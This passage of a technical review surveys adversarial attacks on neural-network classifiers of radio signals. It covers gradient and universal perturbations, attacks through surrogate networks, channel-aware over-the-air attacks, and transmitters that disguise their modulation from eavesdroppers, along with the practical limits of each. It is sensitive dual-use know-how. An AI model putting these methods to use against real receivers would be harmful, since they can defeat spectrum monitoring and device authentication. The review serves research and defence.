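Sadeghi and Larsson tested the idea on RML2016.10a, a data set of simulated signals. It covers eight digital and three analogue modulations at 20 noise levels, from an SNR of −20 dB to 18 dB. Each combination has 1,000 examples, half for training and half for testing. The classifier, VT-CNN2, is a small network associated with the data set. Two convolutional layers slide short filters along the samples to find local patterns, and two more layers combine these patterns into 11 scores, one for each modulation. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, found that VT-CNN2 was only about 80 per cent accurate without an attack, even at the data set's highest SNR.

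The plain fast gradient method always uses all the power allowed, even if a smaller perturbation would do. It also moves away from the correct label without checking which wrong label is nearest. Sadeghi and Larsson corrected both faults. For each possible label, their program calculates the direction that favours that label and searches for the shortest step in that direction that changes the answer. It first tries half the maximum length. If the classifier still gives the correct label, the program searches the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half. Ten rounds of this bisection narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The program then picks the label that needed the shortest step.

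At all three noise levels tested, these perturbations caused total misclassification once their power roughly matched the noise power (a PNR of about 0 dB). They still lowered accuracy considerably at a tenth of the noise power or less.

The search accounts for part of this result. When Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler used an unmodified one-step method at a comparable SNR and PNR, VT-CNN2 kept an accuracy of about 40 per cent. Their simulation also added noise between the attacker and the receiver, so the two experiments do not match exactly. But an attacker who can try every label at many lengths, and needs only one combination to work, should do better than one who takes a single step.

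### One perturbation for many signals

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation once and add it to any incoming signal, without knowing that signal in advance as a tailored perturbation would require. An earlier method from image recognition builds a universal perturbation by attacking a set of examples in turn. Sadeghi and Larsson instead calculate the gradient for each example signal, scale every gradient to length 1, and stack the results as the rows gᵢ of a matrix. The perturbation is the first principal component of this matrix, which is the direction v that best lines up with the gradients, meaning that it maximizes the sum of the squares (gᵢ·v)². With 50 signals, this took 0.3 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the older method, and it fooled the classifier more often.

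Squaring discards the sign, so the gradients of two signals can point in opposite directions and still count as equally well aligned with v. The perturbation then raises the loss for one signal and lowers it for the other, as long as the straight-line approximation holds. This is one reason to expect a universal perturbation to fail on some signals.

At a PSR of −10 dB, the universal perturbation cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half. For a signal with an SNR of 10 dB, this is the same power at which the tailored perturbation caused total misclassification, so the attack is weaker when the attacker doesn't know the signal. The universal perturbation was still far more damaging than jamming with Gaussian noise of equal power. Such noise only doubles the existing noise power, lowering the SNR from 10 dB to 7 dB, and the network was trained on many signals noisier than that but on none with a perturbation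 designed to exploit its weaknesses.

The universal perturbation also worked almost as well when Sadeghi and Larsson shifted it in time by a random amount, wrapping samples from one end to the other. An attacker using it therefore does not have to synchronise with the transmitter. Tailored perturbations are much more sensitive to timing. In tests by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, a weak one misaligned by more than ten samples harmed VT-CNN2 about as much as plain noise did.

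### Attacking through a surrogate

An attacker without the target network can compute the perturbation on a surrogate. The more similar the two networks' gradients are, the better this works. A perturbation of size ε raises the target's loss by about ε‖g‖ cos a, where g is the target's gradient and a is the angle between the two gradients. For a random direction among 256 numbers, cos a is typically about 1/16. A poor surrogate with a cosine of 1/4 would still raise the loss four times as much as noise of the same power, and noise would need 16 times the power to match it.

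Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation on a surrogate with no convolutional layers and applied it to VT-CNN2 with random time shifts. It did about as much damage as one computed on VT-CNN2 itself. This result rests on one pair of networks and one data set, and the study assumed the attacker had that data set. Later studies mostly found that perturbations computed on a surrogate are less effective than those computed on the target network.

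The most detailed comparison is in *Application of adversarial machine learning in protocol and modulation misclassification* by Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler (2022). They attacked a protocol classifier, which decides whether a transmission is Wi-Fi, LTE or 5G, and reduced the attacker's knowledge step by step. The classifier was a recurrent network, which reads the samples in sequence. The table gives its accuracy under a one-step attack, where ε is the largest change to any single number.

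| Basis for the perturbation | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target network itself | 62% | 29% | 11% |
| Same design, different random start to training | 63% | 32% | 16% |
| Same kinds of layers, different sizes | 84% | 50% | 21% |
| One layer fewer | 83% | 48% | 20% |
| Convolutional instead of recurrent network | 84% | 59% | 42% |
| Training signals with different noise | 86% | 47% | 33% |
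| No network: random noise of equal power | 92% | 91% | 91% |

Knowing the target network helps the attacker most when the perturbation is weak. At ε = 0.05, the attacker with the target network reduced accuracy by about 30 percentage points, while the attacker with the wrong type of network reduced it by only 8. At ε = 0.25, even the attacker with the wrong type of network brought accuracy down to 42 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three protocols. Noise of the same power reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

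However, the strongest perturbation in the table was not especially well hidden. The group later measured that ε = 0.25 corresponds to a PSR of about −10 dB. They also give the SNR of their protocol signals as 15 dB, so the perturbation had about three times the power of the noise.

Greater precision can make a perturbation transfer less well. DeepFool moves in steps toward the nearest border and stops as soon as the label changes. When the attacker had the protocol classifier itself, DeepFool cut its accuracy to 8 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the one-step method. But the DeepFool perturbations that Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler computed on surrogates with a different structure did less damage than the one-step perturbations and used more power. A perturbation that only just crosses the surrogate's border has no margin if the target's border lies elsewhere. The perturbations from Sadeghi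 and Larsson's bisection search presumably have the same weakness, since the search trims them to the smallest length that works.

Perturbations also transfer between transformers, networks that cut the signal into short patches and learn which patches to compare. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025, first published in a journal in 2023) computed perturbations on two surrogate transformers. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of −10 dB, where the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power, the undefended target misclassified about 36 per cent of the signals. Some of these errors would have occurred without the attack. With a tenth of that perturbation power, the target still misclassified about 21 per cent, which is probably close to its ordinary error rate. An attacker with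 direct knowledge of the target could raise the error rate at a PNR of −10 dB to about 63 per cent.

The same loss occurs in transmitter identification, where Ma and colleagues computed universal perturbations on simplified versions of the target networks, such as a convolutional network with two fewer layers. At equal PSR, these perturbations succeeded less often than those computed on the targets.

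The method also works on networks other than classifiers. In some experimental radio links, engineers train the transmitter and receiver together as one network, called an autoencoder, and the receiver's half recovers the message directly. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) used surrogates to attack such receivers. The perturbations raised the share of message blocks received incorrectly, including under simulated fading. They were fairly strong, though, with a PSR of −6 dB, or a quarter of the signal's power.

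### Repeated steps and newer networks

The fast gradient method takes one step, using only the gradient at its starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each, so it can follow a curved border between classes. Whenever the perturbation exceeds the power budget, the program scales it back. On VT-CNN2, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found the clearest gain between the first and second steps and little further gain after the first few.

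Classifiers now include transformers and several types of hybrid as well as convolutional and recurrent networks, according to Huang and colleagues, and the newer designs are more accurate. They are not noticeably harder to fool. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, in their 2025 work on vision transformers, attacked 1,000 signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. At a PNR of 0 dB, a multi-step attack defeated an ordinary transformer almost every time, much as Sadeghi and Larsson's search had defeated VT-CNN2 seven years earlier, and three systems with older defences did no better. A single-step attack defeated the same four systems 58 to 73 per cent of the time.

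In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) trained a residual network, a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers, on six simulated waveforms with 1,024 samples each. The network classified every clean signal correctly, but under a multi-step attack with full knowledge of the network, its accuracy fell to about 33 per cent, twice what guessing would give. The researchers limited the change to any sample to 0.1 but gave no power ratio, so their result cannot be compared directly with Sadeghi and Larsson's. This problem is common. In the data used by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, a PSR of −10 dB corresponds to ε = 0.25 for the protocol signals but ε = 0.002 for RML2016.10a, because the second data set stores its signals as much smaller numbers.

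Researchers have also begun to test against a wider range of attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, used seven on RML2018.01A, a larger data set with 24 modulations and 1,024 samples per example. One of the seven needs neither a copy of the network nor a surrogate, because it estimates the gradient by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. This takes about 1,500 trials per signal, 30 in each of 50 steps. An attacker who can only transmit toward someone else's receiver has no obvious way to run these trials.

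One perturbation may in future affect several systems at once. Developers are building wireless foundation models, which are large networks trained once and then adapted to many radio tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) warns that because these tasks share one internal representation of the signal, a perturbation that distorts it could mislead more applications than an attack on a single-task network. This is a plausible inference from the design.

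### What the laboratory setting assumes

In nearly all these experiments, the attacker has direct access to the classifier's input, with no radio channel in between. The experiments also leave out the time needed to prepare a tailored perturbation. At two million samples a second, the 128 samples of an RML2016.10a example last 64 microseconds. In that time an attacker would have to receive the signal, calculate the perturbation and transmit it, and even then it would arrive late. Universal perturbations avoid this problem, so the halving of accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB is a better guide to a live attack than the total misclassification at a PNR of 0 dB.

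The attacker also benefits from training data similar to the target's. A surrogate trained on RML2016.10a learns from the same simulator as its target, with the same 11 modulations and the same method of cutting signals into examples. In the protocol experiments, the attacker with "different" training data had the same waveforms with different random noise. An attacker facing an unfamiliar receiver would have to guess which signals its designers had recorded and which labels they had chosen, so the surrogate would probably resemble the target less.

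In one realistic case, an attacker could add the perturbation in software. Some mobile networks now divide a base station's work among components from different vendors, an arrangement called Open RAN. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic point out that I/Q samples may pass between these components or be stored before a network analyses them. An attacker who had broken into that path could alter the samples directly and, if the samples were stored, could take as long as necessary to calculate the perturbation.

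## Getting the misleading signal to the receiver through the air

An attacker without access to the classifier's input has to transmit the perturbation and let it combine with the target signal at the receiver's antenna. The attacker's amplifier may distort the perturbation before transmission. The perturbation then weakens with distance (path loss), and reflections from walls and vehicles reinforce or partly cancel it (fading). It usually arrives early or late, with an unpredictable phase, and the receiver's filter removes some of its frequencies. Most of these effects only weaken the perturbation, but a wrong phase can make it useless.

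### How a phase error undoes the attack

An I/Q pair works like an arrow whose length is the amplitude and whose direction is the phase. The channel multiplies the arrow's length by a factor |h| and turns it by some angle. Suppose the attacker's estimate of that angle is off by φ. To first order, only the part of the arrow that still points along the gradient raises the loss, and that part is cos φ of the whole. A perturbation of length ε that the attacker aligned with the gradient g therefore changes the loss by about

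ΔL ≈ ε ‖g‖ |h| cos φ

With no channel in the way, |h| is 1 and φ is 0, which gives the ε‖g‖ of the fast gradient method.

The attacker can make up for a small |h| with more power. If path loss cuts the received power by 20 dB, |h| is 0.1 and the attacker needs 100 times the power. But extra power doesn't correct a phase error, which scales the effect by its cosine. An error of 60 degrees halves the effect, and one of 90 degrees removes it. Beyond 90 degrees, the perturbation lowers the loss and makes the classifier more confident of the correct label. If every phase is equally likely, the average effect is zero.

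A 2.4 GHz wave is 12.5 centimetres long, so a path 3 centimetres longer than expected shifts the phase by about 90 degrees. The attacker would need to know the path to the receiver, including reflections, to within about a centimetre, and the phase at which the target signal arrives.

This problem mainly affects a separate emitter. A transmitter that perturbs its own signal mostly avoids it because the channel rotates the phase of the signal and the perturbation equally, and a classifier that handles signals at any phase is affected only by the phase difference between the two.

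The effect of a phase error also depends on whether all the samples share it. If they do, the attack keeps at least half its effect when the error is within 60 degrees of zero, as a third of all possible errors are. If each sample has its own random error, the samples' contributions mostly cancel. For 128 samples of similar importance, the typical effect then falls to about a sixteenth, no better than that of a perturbation in a random direction across the 256 input numbers.

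### Attacks that ignore the channel and attacks that allow for it

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, put a channel between the attacker and VT-CNN2, the classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked directly. Despite the title, they simulated the transmissions. The signals came from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. The attacker was at ten times the reference distance, with a path-loss exponent of 2.7 to represent urban cellular radio. As that exponent is usually defined, a tenfold increase in distance weakens the signal by 27 dB, compared with 20 dB in open air. Random fading and shadowing by obstacles changed the perturbation further.

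The perturbation that Sadeghi and Larsson designed without accounting for a channel had almost no effect once a channel was included. At low perturbation-to-noise ratios (PNR), the classifier was nearly as accurate as with no attack.

Kim and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew the channel exactly and compared ways of using that knowledge. One way is to divide each sample of the desired perturbation by its channel coefficient, so that the channel restores the intended shape. This corrects every phase but uses most of the power on the samples that the channel weakens most. A better way is to multiply each sample of the gradient by the complex conjugate of its coefficient, which reverses the channel's rotation and puts more power where the channel is strong. For a fixed transmitted power, this maximises the first-order change in the loss.

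If two samples matter equally to the classifier, but one has |h| = 1 and the other |h| = 0.1, dividing by the channel puts 99 per cent of the power into the weak sample, while multiplying by the conjugate puts 99 per cent into the strong one and changes the loss about five times as much. The conjugate method also lowered accuracy far more than division in the simulations, so the power of the perturbation that arrives matters as well as its shape. A compromise between the two methods minimises the difference between the perturbation that arrives and the ideal one.

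An untargeted conjugate attack, which accepts any wrong label, was the strongest over most of the range. It can move the signal in whichever direction raises the loss most, while a targeted attack with 11 modulations has only ten directions to choose from, one for each wrong label.

### What the attacker has to know

These attackers knew the classifier, the signal arriving at it and the channel. The researchers removed this knowledge step by step.

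Without knowing the exact channel, the attacker generates many random channels from a known statistical distribution, computes a perturbation for each, and transmits the direction they have most in common (their first principal component). This did much worse than using the exact channel, as expected from the cosine formula. If every phase is equally likely, the perturbations for different channels point in all directions, so they have little in common.

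Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the exact signal. The attacker computed perturbations for 40 signals collected earlier and combined them into one universal perturbation for the known channel. This attack outperformed every other attack with limited information. At high PNR, it also outperformed an attack that used both the exact signal and the channel but divided the perturbation by the channel coefficients.

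The last step was to replace the classifier with a surrogate. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, the longer version of the study, tried two surrogates. One had the target's structure but different training data, and the attack built on it worked about as well as the attack that knew only the distribution of channels. The other had one extra hidden layer of 256 units and represented the most realistic attacker in the study. At high PNR, its attack did roughly as badly as the one that ignored the channel, which made it close to the least effective.

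The exact channel may be the hardest of these things for an attacker to learn. If the receiver also transmits on the same frequency, the attacker can measure the channel from those transmissions, because a radio path affects signals the same way in both directions. The attacker can't do this with an eavesdropper that only listens. The study also assumes that the perturbation is synchronized with the target signal when it arrives, so even its weaker attackers had perfect timing.

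### Reaching several receivers with one transmission

A network operator might place sensors at several sites to authenticate users, and an attacker would want to fool all the sensors at once. In the longer study, a perturbation designed for the channel to one receiver had no effect on a second receiver. Each path shifts the perturbation's phase differently, so a phase that works well at one antenna usually works poorly at another.

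An attacker can reach both receivers in at least two ways. The simpler one computes a separate perturbation for each receiver and transmits a weighted sum. The other, a joint design, adds up the gradients of both classifiers, each corrected for its own channel, and then searches for the wrong label that fools the most receivers. In tests, the joint design did better at every perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR).

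When the two channels had the same statistics, equal weights worked best. When one channel had twice the fading variance of the other, the best weights were two thirds for the weaker channel and one third for the stronger.

An attacker needs more power to reach more receivers. If two receivers need perturbations of equal size at right angles to each other, a combined perturbation with the power of just one has only 1/√2 of the required length in each direction, so the attacker needs twice the power. Ten such receivers would require ten times the power and knowledge of ten channels, but the study tested only two receivers.

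### More antennas

An attacker can also use several antennas. In *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) first divided a fixed power equally among separate attackers at different positions. Each attacker knew its own channel but independently chose which wrong label to aim for. Adding attackers did not lower the classifier's accuracy.

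In the next experiment, one attacker had two antennas. Putting more power into the weaker channel worked worse than using a single antenna, and dividing power in proportion to channel strength worked about as well as a single antenna. The second result is weaker evidence about antennas than it seems, because the method as written makes the antennas' amplitudes add up to the amplitude of a single antenna at full power. With two equal channels, each antenna then sends a quarter of the permitted power, and half the budget goes unused. If the two antennas together used the full budget and their perturbations arrived in phase, the received power would double.

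Switching to the antenna with the strongest channel at each symbol was clearly the best method. In this kind of fading, the better of two independent channels has on average 1.5 times the power of a single one, a gain of 1.8 dB. The best of four has 2.1 times, a gain of 3.2 dB. Each added antenna contributes less than the one before, and in the simulations extra antennas also helped less once the perturbation was strong. Gaussian noise remained a poor attack even with the best choice of antenna.

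Switching antennas at each symbol helps only if the channels change from one symbol to the next, and real channels usually change far more slowly. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* that a 5 GHz Wi-Fi channel stays roughly constant for 20 milliseconds when people walk through it. A 128-sample input lasts 64 microseconds, about a three-hundredth of that. The simulations from 2020 give every sample its own channel coefficient, so they probably overstate both how much switching antennas helps and how badly attacks that ignore the channel fail. In a slow channel, those attacks would succeed when the phase shared by all the samples happened to be favourable.

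### Noise, timing and frequency

Flowers and colleagues measured how the receiver's imperfections affect a transmitter that perturbs its own signal. Their perturbation and signal always arrived together, so a separate emitter would face the phase problem in addition to the losses they found.

Receiver noise sometimes helped the classifier. In one test, noise was added to a BPSK example that the classifier had got wrong at a PSR of −10 dB, with a thousand random trials at each noise level. At an SNR of 17 dB, the classifier already labelled some of the noisy copies correctly. With noise at half the perturbation's power, it was right on average. The perturbation had apparently moved the signal only slightly into the wrong class's region, so noise could push it back out. At a PSR of −8 dB, an eavesdropper with a very clean signal misclassified BPSK nearly every time, while one with an SNR of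 10 dB got it right 20 per cent of the time. The effect varied with the modulation, and a QPSK example stayed misclassified despite the noise.

Timing matters because the attacker computes the perturbation for one slice of the signal, and the classifier may slice the signal at different points. At a PSR of −12 dB, a shift of four samples, or half a symbol, raised the classifier's accuracy by 20 per cent. Shifts longer than one symbol weakened the attack only slightly more. Flowers and colleagues say such misalignment is almost certain because an eavesdropper has to estimate when a transmission begins.

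Frequency errors arise when the receiver tunes slightly off the signal's centre. Flowers and colleagues trained their classifier to tolerate errors of up to 1 per cent of the sample rate, and it did so on clean signals. On perturbed signals, an error of only 0.1 per cent raised its accuracy by about 10 per cent, at SNRs of both 10 dB and 20 dB.

A separate emitter has another frequency problem, because its oscillator never runs at exactly the same rate as the target transmitter's. At 2.4 GHz, a mismatch of one part in a million is 2,400 Hz, which shifts the phase between the two signals by a full cycle about every 0.4 milliseconds. A perturbation that starts with the right phase is therefore half a cycle off after about 0.2 milliseconds, unless the attacker keeps correcting it.

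### Identifying a device while its packet is in the air

Even a universal perturbation can work better when the attacker times it well. Ma and colleagues studied this on packets from LoRa transmitters, low-power radios for sensors and similar devices. Each packet begins with eight identical preamble symbols, each lasting about a millisecond at the settings they used. The simulated attacker uses the first two to detect the packet and synchronise. Processing and travel time take up to another millisecond, so the perturbation covers five or six of the eight symbols.

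This partial perturbation did less damage than one covering the whole preamble, but more than one sent continuously without synchronisation. With more power, it did nearly as much damage as the full version. In the hardest test, the attacker also used different LoRa devices and a different type of network from the target's. At a PSR of −18 dB, the system still misidentified 81.7 per cent of packets, while noise of equal power had almost no effect.

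That figure leaves out the phase problem. The packets were real recordings, made two metres from the transmitters with a clear line of sight, but the classifier's input is a form of spectrogram, and the researchers added the perturbation directly to it. When two waves with amplitudes a and b meet at an antenna, their combined power is

a² + b² + 2ab cos φ

The spectrogram of two overlapping transmissions is not simply the sum of their separate spectrograms, because the last term depends on the phase between them. The test shows that an attack can still work if the attacker misses the start of a packet, but it does not show that the same perturbation would survive transmission.

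### Filters, amplifiers and converters

A receiver normally filters out frequencies outside the wanted signal's band. In the experiments by Flowers and colleagues, a signal with eight samples per symbol occupies about 17 per cent of the sampled band. If a perturbation spread its power evenly over the whole sampled band, a tight filter would remove about 83 per cent of that power, a loss of nearly 8 dB. The attacker can instead confine the perturbation to the signal's band, but this leaves fewer possible perturbations to choose from. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) includes such a filter in its tests of perturbations meant to hide a signal's modulation from an eavesdropper.

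Flowers and colleagues name two further obstacles that they did not measure. A power amplifier's output is not exactly proportional to its input, particularly near full power, so the amplifier distorts the perturbation. The receiver's analogue-to-digital converter rounds every sample to one of a limited number of levels, so the perturbation can only change the digitised signal in fixed steps.

### Designing for many distortions at once

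An attacker who cannot predict the distortion can design the perturbation for all the likely ones. A program repeatedly applies a random phase, delay, attenuation or filter to the perturbation and measures the loss, adjusting the perturbation to raise the average loss over many draws. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes how this method, called expectation over transformation, has been used to print objects that fool image classifiers under a range of physical conditions.

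Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, applied the idea to phase. They judged that an attacker would probably have to coordinate closely with the people under attack to stay in phase with the target transmitter. They trained a network to generate many different perturbations instead of one, and rotated each by a random angle during training.

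Against an undefended modulation classifier, the generator did no better than a single universal perturbation. It did better when the receiver tried to estimate and subtract the perturbation. A single fixed perturbation then lowered accuracy only from 69 to 67 per cent, while the generator's changing perturbations lowered it to 23 per cent. These results all came from simulation, and the random distortion was a single phase rotation. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* argues that the generator's perturbations are not robust to real-world transformations.

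When the phase is completely random, the first-order effect of every perturbation averages to zero, so the calculation has to rely on the curvature of the loss. Curvature can raise the loss whether the perturbation points forwards or backwards. But the curvature effect is proportional to the perturbation's power, while the first-order effect is proportional to the perturbation's amplitude. Cutting the power to a hundredth leaves a tenth of the first-order effect but only a hundredth of the curvature effect. A perturbation that has to work at any phase will therefore generally need more power.

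Ma and colleagues found that perturbations designed to work on any packet succeeded less often than those tailored to a particular one. At a PSR of −40 dB and with full knowledge of the network, tailored perturbations fooled two of their recurrent classifiers almost every time, while universal ones succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on one and 60 per cent on the other. Each further uncertainty about delay, phase or filtering is likely to make the attack less effective.

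### Tests with real transmissions

Byungjun Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues built one of the few systems that transmit perturbations in real time. It is meant to protect the privacy of people in a room against software that infers what they are doing from the way they disturb Wi-Fi signals. A Wi-Fi router begins each packet with a standard preamble, and the receiving device estimates the channel by comparing the preamble it receives with the standard one. The researchers' router adds a perturbation to the preamble, so that the device's channel estimates mislead the software.

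This arrangement avoids the phase problem. If the router sends x + b instead of the known preamble x, the device estimates the channel as

H(x + b)/x = H(1 + b/x)

The perturbation multiplies the estimate by the same factor whatever the true channel H is. A separate emitter would not have this advantage because its signal travels along a different path.

Timing is harder, because the router has no information about which stretch of data the software will analyse. The researchers first used a surrogate network to compute perturbations for complete recordings. They then trained a second network to produce similar perturbations from only the most recent channel measurements, which the router takes from the device's packets. In tests on recorded data from five environments, this reduced the accuracy of seven activity-recognition networks to chance level.

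The live test used software-defined radios, which give full control over the transmitted waveform, because ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not let users alter the preamble. With two antennas at each end, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues achieved an attack success ratio of over 50 per cent, and 99.7 per cent of packets still arrived correctly. The perturbation had 40 per cent of the preamble's power (a PSR of −4 dB), far more than the 1 or 10 per cent common in simulations.

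There is an over-the-air experiment with drone signals, but a comparable test of an attack on a modulation classifier is hard to find in the work of 2025 and 2026. Researchers do run such classifiers on received signals. In *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR*, Padhya, Acharya and colleagues (2025) report an accuracy of 93.48 per cent for their classifier. They also demonstrated it on live signals from an FM transmitter they had built, but did not test it against an attack.

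Recent attack studies often still leave out the channel. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) attacks a network that recovers the transmitted data itself. It adds the perturbation at the receiver's antennas, assumes perfect synchronisation and omits the jammer's path to the receiver. It therefore describes its results as a vulnerability of the receiver model "rather than a realizable over-the-air attack".

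## Transmitters that disguise their own signals

A transmitter can perturb its own signal so that an eavesdropper misidentifies the modulation, which usually makes it hard for the eavesdropper to extract the data or jam the link efficiently. The transmitter controls the timing of the perturbation exactly and avoids most of the problems of a separate emitter. However, the perturbation also reaches the friendly receiver, so the disguise is useful only if that receiver can still decode the message.

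### Evasion against bit errors

Let A be the eavesdropper's accuracy and B the bit error rate at the friendly receiver. Both depend on the perturbation δ. Within some limit on power, the sender looks for the δ that minimises

A(δ) + λB(δ)

where λ sets how much evasion the sender will give up to avoid bit errors.

In BPSK, the transmitter sends I = +1 or −1 with Q = 0, and the receiver reads each bit from the sign of I. At an SNR of 7 dB, noise flips about 0.08 per cent of the bits. Suppose the transmitter moves every symbol by 0.32, a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, and scales the result back to the original power. If the moves are all in Q, half up and half down, the receiver ignores them, but the scaling leaves a little less power in I and the bit error rate rises to 0.13 per cent. If the moves are in I, half towards zero and half away from it, the rate rises to about 1 per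 cent because the receiver misreads the symbols nearer zero far more often.

Suppose moving the symbols in Q cuts the eavesdropper's accuracy to 60 per cent and moving them in I cuts it to 50 per cent. With λ = 5, the totals are 0.61 and 0.55, so the sender should accept the extra errors and move the symbols in I. With λ = 50, the totals are 0.66 and 0.99, so the sender should move them in Q.

### Perturbing each block of symbols

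Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, simulated a sender with eight modulations and an eavesdropper whose convolutional network labelled blocks of 128 I/Q pairs. The friendly receiver had no information about the perturbation, but it could correct some errors because the sender used an error-correcting code that turned every two data bits into three transmitted bits. The perturbation had about 7 per cent of the block's energy, a PSR of −11.5 dB.

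The simplest design takes repeated gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss and relies on the power limit to keep bit errors down. A second design subtracts λ times the bit error rate from the loss. A count of errors has no usable gradient, so the program estimates one by adding and subtracting small random changes and comparing the resulting error rates. A third design removes the part of each step that would change the bit error rate, much like moving BPSK symbols only along the Q axis.

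The table gives the eavesdropper's accuracy against the simplest design at an SNR of 20 dB. GFSK and CPFSK carry data in small frequency shifts, and 4-PAM uses four amplitudes.

| Modulation | Unaltered signal | Perturbed signal |
|---|---|---|
| GFSK | 100% | 2% |
| 8-PSK | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7% |
| 4-PAM | 100% | 9.6% |
| 16-QAM | 48% | 37.6% |
| 64-QAM | 52.6% | 37.6% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
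| CPFSK | 100% | 96.3% |

The average fell from 87 to 33 per cent, but results varied widely between modulations. Perturbed BPSK still looked unlike any of the other modulations, and CPFSK barely changed shape, so a sender using either would gain little from the perturbation.

Bit errors varied just as much between modulation types. With an eavesdropper trained at an SNR of 10 dB, BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK had no errors after decoding, even with four times the perturbation energy. 64-QAM has 64 points close together, so a small shift often turns one into another, and its bit error rate stayed high even on a clean channel. At SNRs of 12 dB and above, the designs that take account of bit errors evaded the eavesdropper about as well as the simplest one and caused far fewer errors, though still more than unaltered 64-QAM has. A stronger code, with one data bit for every two transmitted, removed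 the 64-QAM errors at SNRs of 16 dB and above but cut the data rate by a quarter.

These senders could compute gradients on the eavesdropper's own network. When Hameed and colleagues used a separately trained network of the same design instead, the perturbation worked about as well at medium SNRs but clearly worse at high ones.

### Training a network to alter the signal

A gradient attack has to compute a new perturbation for every block, which is a lot of computation for a small radio. It also ignores the message, and *Adversarial RFML* found that the signal quickly became unintelligible. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley therefore introduced a "communications-aware" attack in 2019. They trained a second network to produce the perturbation in a single pass, penalizing bit errors during training.

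DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, refined the method. Their network minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α L_evasion + β L_communication + γ L_power, with α + β + γ = 1

The evasion loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the eavesdropper's confidence in the correct modulation. The communication loss multiplies the bit error rate by the distance the symbols have moved. The distance provides a gradient for training, and the error rate makes the correction larger when more bits are wrong. The power loss is the perturbation's energy divided by the signal's energy.

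Flowers's original network added 8 to 10 per cent to the transmitted power and put much of the perturbation outside the signal's band. The refined network outputs the whole altered signal at the original power. It also trains with an error-correcting code, so it can learn which changes the code will correct. For QPSK and a code that sends seven bits for every four of data, it reached a bit error rate of 0.1 per cent at an SNR 1.5 to 2 dB lower than a network trained without the code. Some of that gain comes from the code itself. When the network trained without the code also perturbed coded signals, the advantage shrank to roughly 25 per cent.

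In the paper's plots for the same QPSK test, training with the code left the eavesdropper's accuracy unchanged over about half the range of SNRs and raised it slightly elsewhere. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced bit errors but made the eavesdropper more accurate. Training requires the eavesdropper's confidence p, so this is also a white-box attack. The simulated channel had noise and a random delay but no fading.

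### Keeping the change inside the signal's band

A network trained to avoid bit errors would push the perturbation out of band because the friendly receiver filters out those frequencies, so changes there cause almost no errors. However, the eavesdropper can remove the perturbation with the same filter, and the extra energy beside the signal may reveal the disguise.

*Dual-Domain Constraints* measured how much a filter helps the eavesdropper, using 26 modulations at an SNR of 18 dB and a PSR of −20 dB. Four ordinary gradient methods fooled the classifier on 92 to 98 per cent of signals without a filter and 41 to 45 per cent with one. The researchers then filtered the gradient at each step to keep the perturbation in band, and limited it to the stretches of signal that most influenced the classifier. This version succeeded on 93 per cent of signals without the filter and 90 per cent with it.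 They did not measure bit errors, which matter most here because a perturbation that survives the eavesdropper's filter is likely to survive the friendly receiver's too.

DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020), in *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, did measure them. They replaced the power loss with a spectral deception loss, which takes the Fourier transforms of the perturbation and the original signal and penalises the differences. One version averages the squared differences, so a few large ones dominate. The other uses the Huber loss, which for a difference d is

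d²/2 if |d| ≤ 1, and |d| − 1/2 otherwise

so large differences count for less. The squared version barely improved on the old power loss. The Huber version kept the perturbation mostly in band, but with weights of 0.5 for evasion, 0.2 for communication and 0.3 for the spectrum, it caused many more bit errors. Changing the weights to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 reduced the errors and left the spectrum much the same, but the eavesdropper was right more often.

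DelVecchio and colleagues judged the spectra by eye. They left open whether a program trained to spot altered signals would still find these.

### Sending a different modulation

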